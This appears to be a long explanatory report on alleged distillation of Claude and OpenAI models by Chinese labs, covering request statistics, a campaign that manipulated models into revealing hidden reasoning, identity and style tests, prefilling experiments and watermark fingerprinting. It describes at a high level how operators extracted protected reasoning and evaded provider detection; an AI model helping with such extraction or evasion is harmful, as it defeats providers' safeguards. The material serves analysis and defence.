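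The volume of exchanges alone is not enough to show that the accounts were working for Alibaba. It averages about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days. A reseller with 25,000 Chinese programmers as customers could easily produce that, because a model working on a coding task may need dozens of exchanges to read files, run commands and correct its mistakes. Anthropic would have to use the prompts and metadata to show the connection to Alibaba.

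Anthropic's September report described much larger campaigns. It attributed them to seven labs in China, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. About three quarters of them, 151 million between May and July, came from a campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A news story carried by 93.5 The Lloyd, an American radio station, more cautiously attributes that campaign to operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba.

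The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so adding them would probably count some exchanges twice. The June accusation implies about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, the traffic after June 5 must have averaged more than 2 million a day to reach 151 million by the end of July. Either the operators more than tripled their pace after June 5, or Anthropic later connected traffic to Alibaba that it had missed. A provider's total includes only the traffic it has linked to the accused company, so the total can change a good deal as the provider finds new links.

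The September report also described ways of collecting answers that leave fewer of the usual signs. According to ClawBeat, some operators fed Claude conversations that people had held with the operators' own models, and Xiaomi replayed users' conversations and coding sessions. Other operators silently passed their customers' requests to Claude. Because real users wrote these prompts, they vary as much as ordinary traffic and contain no template for a provider to find. These users may not know that a second company has received their words.

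Some operators bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. Suppose a programmer in Shanghai pays a reseller for access to Claude and uses it to repair a website, and the reseller then sells the conversation to a lab. Anthropic's records would contain an ordinary request sent through a reseller. Because the lab never contacted Anthropic's servers, no IP address, payment card or metadata could connect it to the request. Anthropic could learn of the sale only from another source, such as an informant, an advertisement or an undercover purchase.

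These methods weaken the accusation as well as the defence. Anthropic would see the same requests whether a company that forwards its customers' questions to Claude was saving the answers for training or just passing off a better model's work as its own.

### OpenAI's disclosure and Moonshot

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a smaller campaign to obtain "protected reasoning", its term for the reasoning traces that it hides from users. These traces are more valuable than ordinary answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning where they could read it. They did not break into a database or reach other users' stored conversations.

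Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity began at a low level on July 1 and grew slowly. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that matched the pattern it was looking for. By July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation that day.

OpenAI worded its accusation more narrowly than most headlines did. It was not sure that all of the activity was related, and it attributed only a "core cluster" to people connected with Moonshot. It did not say how many of the 15,000 users or their requests belonged to that cluster. Johnson's article describes these people first as associated with Moonshot and elsewhere as working on its behalf. Only the latter description means they were doing the company's business, since an associate could be a contractor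 or an employee acting alone. Ruberry reported simply that OpenAI had accused Moonshot.

OpenAI was also careful about the purpose, calling the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which leaves room for other explanations. Security researchers might try the same thing to see whether it works, and some outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, but a few researchers would be unlikely to need 15,000 accounts.

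Johnson found no technical evidence or reasoning in OpenAI's post to support the attribution. OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

### Requests per account

The published figures show how differently operators can spread their requests.

| Activity | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each | Period |
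|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as alleged by Anthropic | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 | not given |
| Alibaba, as alleged by Anthropic in June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | about 1,150 | 45 days |
| Peak of the campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | about 4 | 2 days |

An average of 670 requests could be heavy or light use, depending on the period it covers. Over one week it would be about 96 requests a day, which is a lot for a person typing questions. Over three months it would be about seven a day. A limit low enough to block either rate would also block many programmers whose coding tools send requests automatically.

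The February average also combines labs with very different usage per account. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. Even if it used 900, they averaged nearly 3,800 exchanges each. The remaining accounts, about 23,000 used by DeepSeek and MiniMax, averaged around 570. A limit on each account would have caught Moonshot's heavily used accounts first, even though MiniMax collected nearly four times as many exchanges.

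At the peak of the campaign against OpenAI, the average suspicious user sent about two requests a day. Any usage limit low enough to catch that would have been too strict for real customers, and an investigator who looked at a single account would have found almost nothing. OpenAI could find the campaign because the requests tried to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning. Few customers do this, so even one attempt is suspicious, unlike a request for help with a spreadsheet.

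An operator who spreads requests this thinly needs many accounts. At four requests per account, 13 million exchanges would take more than 3 million accounts, and each sign-up gives the provider another chance to notice something wrong. The method therefore suits small collections of very useful material. If all 15,000 suspicious users had sent requests at the peak rate of four each, they would have made about 60,000, less than half of what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Those requests could still have been more valuable, because the users were seeking reasoning traces.

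### Account checks and hidden reasoning

Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories it says fraudulent customers exploited most. OpenAI banned the accounts it had identified, improved its sign-up controls and expanded its monitoring of network traffic. Such checks make each account more expensive and harder to open, so they most affect operators who need thousands of accounts.

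A thief can avoid these checks altogether. ClawBeat reports that the operators in Anthropic's September cases used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A stolen key belongs to an account that has already passed every check, so the provider's records point first to the victim. Stricter checks also burden the students and small companies that these programmes exist to help.

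Hiding a model's reasoning limits what a distiller can take from an ordinary answer. Claude normally shows users only a summary of its thinking, as Сизов notes, and OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning encrypted. Hiding the reasoning also makes distillers easier to spot, since they have to ask for it in unusual ways. Anthropic has built a detector for requests meant to extract hidden reasoning. Such a detector will sometimes flag a request from a student who only wants to see the steps of a proof.

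The July campaign showed that a model's hidden reasoning can be exposed. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw the operators used, but says other companies' models have the same flaw. The American agencies also report that distillers automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one, and check the quality of the answers in case the provider has altered them.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic said it published its February findings "to make the evidence available" to everyone with a stake in the outcome. It published totals, the types of evidence used and an approximation of one prompt, but no logs, account names or network addresses. OpenAI disclosed even less about its attribution, and CyberScoop notes that the White House gave no details of how it reached its conclusion about Kimi K3.

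Providers have good reasons for this secrecy. The logs contain customers' private conversations, and publishing the details that exposed one distiller would show others what to hide. But a provider with weak evidence could give the same reasons. The secrecy also means an innocent company can do little more than deny the accusation, because it can't investigate accounts that nobody has identified to it.

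The U.S. agencies' September 8 advisory appears to support the American companies. In it, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens. They also say that DeepSeek used distillation to train its V3 and R1 models, that Alibaba used it to improve Qwen, and that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategies. American providers' logs alone could not establish these last three claims. The agencies may have intelligence from inside the Chinese companies, which would be new evidence, or they may be drawing conclusions from what American companies told them, in which case their agreement adds little. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI industry as a whole.

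China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Anthropic and the agencies agree that the technique is legitimate but object to how the companies obtained the answers. A general defence of distillation does not address whether anyone used false accounts.

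### The GPT-6 Astra reports

On October 28, 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. These were DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on October 17, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched the following week. The report cited people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), so the claim rests on their accounts instead of traffic data.

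These reports concern a different episode from the one OpenAI disclosed in September. OpenAI says it stopped that campaign on July 28, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* notes that Astra was released in early September. DeepSeek therefore had about six weeks to collect Astra's answers, train on them and launch its model. That would be very little time to build a large model from scratch, but it could be enough to add new examples to the later training of an existing one. Reuters describes V4.1-Flash 1017 as an upgrade, which fits the second possibility.

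The labs turned to Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). If so, the safeguards may have worked but only moved the collection to a competitor. Anthropic would then see less suspicious traffic even though the labs were distilling as much as before.

IBTimes UK cautions that the allegations rest largely on anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence confirms them. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented when the Thai news site RYT9 covered the story on October 29. What the sources could know depends on where they work. Employees of DeepSeek or Moonshot could know what went into the training data, which OpenAI could not learn from its logs. Employees of an American provider would more likely be inferring it from traffic. The phrase "direct knowledge" could describe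 either group.

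## Names, style and reasoning as signs of copying

Private logs and anonymous sources give outsiders little to check, but anyone can put questions to the finished models. The easiest test is to ask a model its name. People also compare how models write, and in August 2026 a group of researchers compared how models reason.

### Models that give the wrong name

By July 18, 2026, people on social media were sharing a conversation in which Moonshot's new Kimi K3 answered, "I am Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic." GenK's *Kimi K3 của Trung Quốc bất ngờ tự nhận là Claude* (2026) reported growing suspicion that Moonshot had distilled Claude and noted that the company had not yet commented.

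*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* had tested this more carefully on July 17. With no system prompt, K3 gave its name as Kimi in six of ten runs and as Claude in four. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often K3 names Claude (anything from 17% to 69% would fit), but none of the six other models in the study named a different model when asked directly. In a repeat test on July 20, K3 called itself Kimi every time. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers. One added line of instructions might be enough, so a company could remove this sign without changing anything the model has learned.

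Anthropic had a similar problem after it released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28. Within hours, some people who asked the model in Chinese what it was got the answer Qwen, the name of Alibaba's models. A Chinese AI commentator posted a screenshot and claimed that Anthropic had distilled Qwen, as Gjorgjievski recounts in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* (2026). Weeks later, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. If a wrong name were proof of copying, Opus 4.8's answers would prove that Anthropic had copied Qwen.

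Many models sometimes give the wrong name for themselves. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* tested 190 models with eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, although the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. An earlier survey of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found that more than a third gave wrong names. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%. K2.5 sometimes introduced itself as Claude when the user had typed only "hi".

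### Why a model gives the wrong name

When asked its name, a language model continues the text with something likely rather than looking the name up. Its maker normally puts the right name in the system prompt, which is part of that text. Both surveys left out the system prompt and avoided services that secretly add one, so the names the models gave had to come from their training.

That training includes a lot of text by and about other chatbots. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, almost any model trained as an assistant would say OpenAI had made it, because ChatGPT was the only well-known example of an assistant on the web. The web now has text from many assistants. Gjorgjievski points out that Alibaba gives Qwen away under a permissive licence and that Qwen works in 119 languages, so its self-introductions have spread widely, especially on Chinese sites. Anthropic could have collected them from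 the web without ever querying Qwen.

The effect of language supports this explanation. In the larger survey, Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when asked in Chinese. Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Both patterns make sense if a model without a system prompt tends to name the assistants mentioned most in its training data for that language. They don't quite rule out distillation, because Anthropic could have used Qwen's answers only in its Chinese training data, which would produce the same result.

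Resellers that substitute another model for Claude may explain some of the wrong names, but not all of them. A reseller can charge for Opus 4.8 and forward the questions to a cheaper model such as Qwen. But *Who do LLMs self-identify as* found about the same rate of wrong names through Anthropic's own service as through Amazon's and through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. Google's cloud service gave a significantly higher rate for Opus 4.8, so the way a company runs a model may also matter.

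Training on another model's answers can also lead a model to give the wrong name for itself, and here the Kimi models look more suspicious than Opus. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time, which suggests one main source. A model called Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names far more often, in 88% of its answers, but spread them over more than a dozen identities, as a model that had merely read about many chatbots might do.

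A model that gives inconsistent answers about its identity may still have been distilled. Models generate words partly at random, so a distilled model that had learned both "I am Kimi" and "I am Claude" would switch between them. Gjorgjievski argues that distillation would make a model fail the same way every time, and so treats Opus 4.8's changing answers as evidence against it. The range of names is more informative. Opus sometimes named Qwen and sometimes DeepSeek, whereas K3 switched only between its own name and Claude's.

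Nvidia's Nemotron models tend to call themselves Qwen or ChatGPT. This is consistent with the publicly documented fact that the latest of them were distilled largely from Chinese open-weight models.

According to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the start of K3's answers and let it continue, and K3 produced dated version names such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Real Claude models do not describe themselves this way, so K3 probably didn't learn to do so from Claude's answers about itself. The version names do appear in software logs of calls to Claude, which a distiller would have in bulk, but they also appear in a lot of public code. The Qwen and GPT models that Greenblatt used as controls never named Claude in 48 attempts each, but most of K3's wrong answers came from a single wording of the question.

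A model that gives its own name correctly also provides little evidence that it wasn't copied. One reader commenting on the K3 study pointed out that a distiller could replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data. Developers also train models not to claim to be ChatGPT. K3's reasoning traces may reflect such training, since Greenblatt found that when they mention a maker to avoid naming, it is OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. A wrong name, meanwhile, could come from training on unfiltered web text without any deliberate copying.

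### Whether the manner goes with the name

The K3 study tested the prompt "You are Claude" on seven models. If K3 had absorbed Claude's whole character, the prompt should have brought that character out, but K3 accepted the name in only five of ten runs and its behaviour barely changed.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 gave uncensored answers about subjects that China censors 17% of the time under its own identity and 85% of the time under Claude's. But telling GLM only that its maker was a Western company raised the figure to between 62% and 81%. Most of the increase therefore came from the idea of a Western developer. Without that control, the increase would have looked like strong evidence that GLM had copied from Claude.

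The researchers also counted verbal habits in answers to questions meant to elicit lies from a model. The table gives the percentage of answers containing each habit.

| Habit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 told it is Claude | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises of honesty "with you" | 88 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 42 |
| "Genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 56 | 48 | 28 | 69 |
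| "I appreciate" | 1 | 0 | 21 | 23 | 11 | 61 |
| Em dashes | 0 | 92 | 95 | 92 | 54 | 93 |

K3 sometimes called itself Claude, but it wrote more like GPT on the two habits that best separate Claude from GPT. When told to be Claude, GLM used "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% for the real Claude. A model could learn this exaggerated style from other people's imitations and descriptions of Claude. The researchers picked the habits by hand and call this part of the study exploratory.

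### Recognising a model by its style

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell two writers apart, so nobody has to choose the habits by hand. In 2025, Sun and colleagues used classifiers to match texts to the models that wrote them, and Lee and colleagues tried to measure distillation by looking for leaked names and similar answers. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues used a simple classifier on reasoning traces.

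Theirs counts every run of three, four or five characters in a text. If $f_j$ is the relative frequency of run $j$, the estimated probability that model A wrote the text, and not model B, is

$$P(A \mid \text{text}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j f_j)}}$$

Training adjusts the constant $b$ and the weights $w_j$ until the formula gives high values for A's texts and low ones for B's. Runs of characters that A uses more often end up with positive weights, and those that B uses more often end up with negative ones. The researchers scaled the counts so that the classifier could not use a trace's length. They tested it only on problems that were not in its training data, because it might otherwise have learned to recognise the problems.

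The researchers scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen trace from model A a higher score than one from the other model. An AUC of 1 means the classifier always separates the two models, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. When they split a single model's traces in two and tried to tell the halves apart, they got AUCs between 0.45 and 0.53.

Different models are easy to tell apart. The researchers compared six open-weight models (Kimi K3, K2.6 and K2.5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V3.1 and Inkling) with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 90 mathematics and programming problems. Without any intervention, every pairing of an open model with a closed one scored 0.96 or higher, so none of the six simply writes like Claude or GPT. An open model could still have copied one of them, since later training can give a student model a style of its own.

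Word frequencies can also sort many models into groups. Panfilov and colleagues pooled the open models' traces as a background and listed, for each model, the 40 words and short phrases that it used most distinctively. They measured the overlap of two lists, $A$ and $B$, as

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{k}{80 - k}$$

where $k$ is the number of entries the lists share. Twelve shared entries give 12/68, or about 0.18. To draw a family tree, an analyst can treat $1 - J$ as the distance between two models, join the closest pair into one branch, and repeat until a single tree remains.

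Such a tree can easily mislead because it looks like a genealogy. The procedure joins models into branches whether or not they share any ancestry, and it doesn't show which model learned from which. In the classifier scores, for example, Moonshot's K2.6 scored 0.94 against K2.5's reasoning, while GLM-5.2, from a different company, scored 0.95 and Moonshot's K3 scored 1.00. A tree based on these figures would put GLM in the Kimi family and K3 outside it.

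### The "Stolen Thoughts" comparison

Hidden reasoning should be better evidence of copying than names or finished answers, because much less of it is on the web for a developer to collect innocently. In the paper widely known as "Stolen Thoughts", Panfilov and colleagues obtained hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models through a weakness that can no longer be exploited. They mainly wanted to show that the weakness was dangerous, but in an appendix they also examine whether open-weight models had learned from such traces. The operators in OpenAI's September disclosure were seeking the same kind of material.

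The researchers used a technique called prefilling. They put the first few words of a closed model's trace at the start of an open model's reasoning, then let the open model write the rest of its reasoning and the whole answer. The idea is that the opening might lead a model trained on many Claude traces to continue in Claude's manner, but would not have this effect on other models.

Their clearest result concerns the visible answers. They gave 30 difficult exam questions, half of them scientific or mathematical, to Kimi K3 and Inkling, with and without the opening 1% of Opus 4.8's reasoning, which was sometimes only five tokens. They measured how many of the words and short phrases in the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer also appeared in the open model's answer. For each question they sampled up to 100 answers and kept the closest match, which raises all the scores, both with and without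 the opening. As a control, they also gave K3 and Inkling the openings of each other's reasoning.

| Model answering | Opening taken from | Questions | Overlap without opening | Overlap with opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
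| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.337 | 0.359 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Other | 0.263 | 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | Science and mathematics | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | Other | 0.306 | 0.320 |

Each row compares the answer with one from the model that supplied the opening. With an Opus opening, K3's answers moved towards Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions, far more than chance would explain. None of the changes in the other six rows were significant by the researchers' test. On a physics question about photons in a ring of seven cavities, K3 with the opening used the same heading as Opus, "Setting Up the Problem", and an almost identical first sentence. Without the opening, it used no heading and different wording.

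Without help, K3 was less like Opus than Inkling was, so a test of ordinary answers alone would have pointed to the wrong model. K3 also has at least two ways of writing, and a few words can switch it from one to the other.

Some of the training examples for Inkling, the control, came from Kimi K2.5. Any of Claude's traits that Inkling picked up from them would have narrowed the gap between Inkling and K3, so they can't explain the difference the researchers found.

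The reasoning itself changed much less. The researchers used four-word openings, removed those words before comparing the traces, and ran each of the six open models four times on the 90 problems. An Opus opening lowered GLM-5.2's AUC against Opus from 0.99 to 0.94, and K3's from 0.99 to 0.97. An opening from GPT-5.6 Sol lowered K3's AUC against Sol from 0.97 to 0.93. Even at that AUC, the lowest of the three, the classifier ranked a pair of traces correctly 93% of the time. When the researchers gave the models a piece of their own earlier reasoning instead, the AUCs did not change.

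Comparing lists of distinctive phrases gave the same result as the classifier. GLM and K3 shared none of Opus's 40 phrases before the Opus opening. Afterwards GLM shared 15 and K3 shared 12, mostly variations on "hmm, let me reconsider" and "let me think about". K3 already shared 12 phrases with Sol before any opening, including hedges such as "perhaps" and "likely". In separate tests, Greenblatt had also found K3's reasoning closer in style to OpenAI's models. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, but K3's ordinary reasoning points more towards OpenAI.

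The researchers varied the length of the opening to test whether the models were picking up a style from the words in front of them. If they were, their output should keep changing as the opening gets longer. GLM took on Opus's phrases after a single word, and K3's overlap with Opus was complete at about four, so the opening seems to have cued something the models had already learned. K3's drift towards Sol was more gradual and was still growing at 16 words, where its AUC reached 0.89.

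An opening from Kimi K2.5, used as a control, also moved K3 towards Opus, to an AUC of 0.96, slightly further than Opus's own opening had. The effect was weaker when measured by shared phrases (an overlap of 0.13, against 0.18). K2.5's openings may contain traces of Claude's style, which would fit K2.5's tendency to identify itself as Claude. Or any opening in full sentences may shift K3 from its usual clipped notes to a fuller style that happens to resemble Claude's. Testing an opening written by a person would help to distinguish these explanations.

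The length of the reasoning shows a similar mixture. K3's median trace fell from 5,700 tokens to 2,500 after an Opus opening, and Opus's own median is 1,100. The four-word opening doesn't specify how long to think, so K3 must have associated that kind of opening with short reasoning. But the K2.5 opening also cut K3's median, to 3,500, so part of the effect is not specific to Opus.

The researchers also checked whether the open models had memorised closed models' text. Multiplying a model's token probabilities gives the probability $p$ that it would write a particular 16-token passage exactly. The chance of getting the passage at least once in $n$ attempts is

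$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

K3 would need around 10 billion attempts to reproduce a passage of Opus's reasoning on the exam questions. That is far fewer than DeepSeek V4 Flash or Inkling would need, but still too many to indicate practical memorisation.

Opus's visible answers were easier to reproduce. Given all of Opus's reasoning, K3 needed about 100,000 attempts, GLM about 10 million, and DeepSeek and Inkling more than 100 trillion. All four worked from the same reasoning, so its content can't explain a gap that large. On 10 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, K3 needed only about 100 attempts to match a passage of Sol's answer, even when it worked from its own reasoning. No other model did this within 100 million attempts, even though contest solutions tend to follow stock phrasing.

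A related measure, perplexity, was less useful. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text predictable:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid q, t_{<i})\right)$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $t_i$ is the trace's $i$-th token and $N$ is the number of tokens. For GLM-5.2, the four sources whose traces came closest in perplexity to its own were four consecutive Anthropic models. This is only weak evidence that GLM-5.2 was trained on their output, because all but two of the open models assigned higher perplexity to their own reasoning than to other models' reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues warn against using the measure to confirm that two models are similar.

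The researchers also say the comparison as a whole cannot establish that distillation caused the resemblance. The set of problems was small and relied heavily on benchmarks. The recovered traces may differ from the originals. The researchers ran the open models through several outside companies and could not control those companies' set-ups, which may have changed the results. In The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*, co-author Joachim Schaeffer said "there's no proof" but called the results consistent with distillation.

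Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all acknowledged the researchers' report before publication, and the researchers could not repeat the extraction afterwards. The companies' replies addressed the security weakness but not whether anyone had trained on stolen reasoning. Moonshot denies the White House's accusation about K3.

The results for K3 are hard to explain by chance. They make it more likely that text resembling Claude's and GPT's output went into its training, but they don't show how it got there. Moonshot could have queried the closed models, bought transcripts from resellers, or trained on text that others had published. Panfilov and colleagues easily found 6,708 work sessions by Claude, GPT and Gemini models that users had posted on public sites. The makers of closed models also used to show their models' reasoning in plain text, so some older traces are probably still in circulation.

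### How likely a flagged model is to be a copy

Shared web text matters so much because of the arithmetic of testing. Suppose a test correctly flags 90% of models whose developers collected and trained on a certain teacher's answers, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Suppose also that one model in five really is such a copy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model is a copy is

$$P(\text{copy} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.20}{0.90 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80} \approx 0.82$$

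In a group of 100 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 copies and 4 of the 80 others, so 18 of the 22 flagged models are copies.

Now suppose the innocent developers have all trained on web pages full of the teacher's answers. Their models pick up some of the teacher's phrases, and perhaps its name, so the test flags more innocent models without catching any more copies.

| False positive rate | Innocent models flagged, of 80 | Chance that a flagged model is a copy |
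|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 82% |
| 10% | 8 | 69% |
| 20% | 16 | 53% |
| 40% | 32 | 36% |

At a false positive rate of 20%, a flag is weak evidence of copying. The rate is also hard to measure, because a tester needs models that certainly did not copy the teacher. Models released before the teacher existed are the obvious choice, but they also predate the web pages full of its answers. The test would rarely flag these older models by mistake, but it would wrongly flag too many recent models trained on those pages.

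The result also depends on the assumed share of models that are copies, which nobody knows. If that share were one in twenty, the original test's 82% would fall to 49%.

By this estimate, asking a model its name is a very poor test for copying if a single wrong answer counts as failure. About 60 of every 100 models would fail. If 20 of the 100 were copies and all 20 failed, two thirds of the failures would still be false positives. Counting only models that repeatedly give the same wrong name would work better, but no one has measured by how much.

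An accuser may reply that a model failed two tests, for instance on its name and its style. The second test adds little evidence if the same thing makes both tests wrong, as with Larch's two checks on its customers' accounts. A web page on which Claude introduces itself and then answers a question can teach a model both Claude's name and its phrasing.

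## Marks left by the teacher and statistical tests by query

Names and phrasing are weak evidence of copying because a model can learn them from public web pages. The owner of a teacher model can plant a more distinctive pattern in the teacher's text, based on a secret random key. A student trained on the text may pick up some of the pattern. Because the key is random, the owner can calculate how often a model not trained on the text would match the pattern by chance, which is not possible for names or phrasing.

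### A green-list watermark

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, describe how it works:

1. The owner picks a secret key.
2. Before the model writes each token, a program combines the key with the last few tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary. A fraction $\gamma$ of it, often half, becomes the green list. The same preceding tokens always produce the same list, but to anyone without the key the lists look random.
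3. The program adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token, and the model then draws its next token as usual.

If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, $\delta = 2$ raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88%. But if a red token starts at 99.9%, its probability falls only to about 99.3%, even when every alternative is green. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices between several plausible tokens, and rarely changes a fact or a sum.

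To check a text, the owner uses the key to rebuild the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If $g$ of the $n$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. With 10,000 tokens and $\gamma = 0.5$, chance would make about 5,000 green, give or take 50. If the owner counts 5,200, then $z = 200/50 = 4$, and a score that high would occur by chance about once in 32,000 tests. Xu and colleagues use a more cautious bound, $e^{-2n(g/n-\gamma)^2}$, which gives about one in 3,000 for the same count.

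The result depends heavily on the amount of text. If 520 of 1,000 tokens were green, the share would still be 52%, but $z$ would be only 1.26. A $z$ at least that high occurs by chance in about one test in ten.

### How a student inherits the pattern

Marked text contains slightly more green tokens than ordinary text, so a student trained on it learns to predict them slightly more often. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues showed that this leaves a measurable trace in the student. They called such text "radioactive" because it contaminates models trained on it.

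The student's version of the pattern is weaker than the teacher's. Each green list depends on the tokens before it, so the student has to learn the lists one at a time, and it learns best the ones that follow common phrases. The student sees the same list many times if the list depends only on the previous token, but if it depends on the previous three, most combinations are too rare to teach the student much. The rest of the student's training also weakens the pattern, because it favours neither green nor red tokens.

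When the student's weights are public, the test for this trace can be very sensitive. In the procedure given by *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), the tester feeds marked text into the suspect model, records the token the model considers most likely at each position, and counts how many of these predictions are green. The tester ignores repeated sequences, because the model might be copying a green token from earlier in the passage. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that this test could identify students that had inherited any of three different watermarks. The strongest result had a probability of $3.7 \times 10^{-110}$ of arising by chance.

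The *TextSeal* test used the same answers the student had trained on. An outsider would not have them, but a provider might. Anthropic's logs should contain the answers Claude gave to the accounts that Anthropic links to Moonshot. If Anthropic had marked Claude's text at the time, it could have run those answers through Kimi's published weights and looked for the pattern.

### Claude's watermark

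Claude did not yet watermark its text during the campaigns that Anthropic has described. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 14, 2026) announced that future Claude models would. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies to models launched in the EU from August 2, and the company is adding it to older models over several months. There, Anthropic gives compliance with the EU AI Act as the reason and does not mention distillation.

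The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words would fit, a language model normally uses a random number to choose between them. Claude now derives that number from the key and the few words that came before. Its choices still look random over a long text, but the key favors the same choice whenever the same few words come before it, and a student model can learn that pattern. Anthropic reports no effect on the quality of Claude's answers.

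The watermark is less useful against distillers for two reasons. It is sparse in code, where changing a token often breaks the program, and coding was among the main targets of the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax. It also carries no information about the customer. If Anthropic found the pattern in a rival's model, it would know that the model had probably trained on Claude's text, but not how the developer had obtained that text. A separate key for each suspicious account would narrow down the source, but Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key can identify a user or organisation.

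### Antidistillation fingerprinting

A green list favours every green token equally, even those that hardly suit the sentence. An owner who makes $\delta$ large enough for students to learn the pattern may therefore make the teacher's answers worse. In February 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed favouring the green tokens from which a student would learn the most.

They don't know which model a distiller will train, so they use a small open model, the proxy, to stand in for it. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the proxy gives to token $t$, and let $L$ be the total probability it gives to the green list $S$. Ideally, the teacher would favour each token in proportion to

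$$\Delta_t = \langle \nabla_\theta \log q_t,\ \nabla_\theta L \rangle$$

The first gradient is the direction in which training on $t$ would move the proxy's weights $\theta$. The second is the direction that would make green tokens more likely. When the two align, a student trained on $t$ should produce more green tokens.

Computing this for every token in the vocabulary would be too slow. The researchers assume that all the tokens' scores are about equally easy to change, and that changing one leaves the others alone. Apart from constants that don't affect the choice of token, the formula then becomes

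$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. The teacher adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to each token's score, with $\lambda$ setting the strength.

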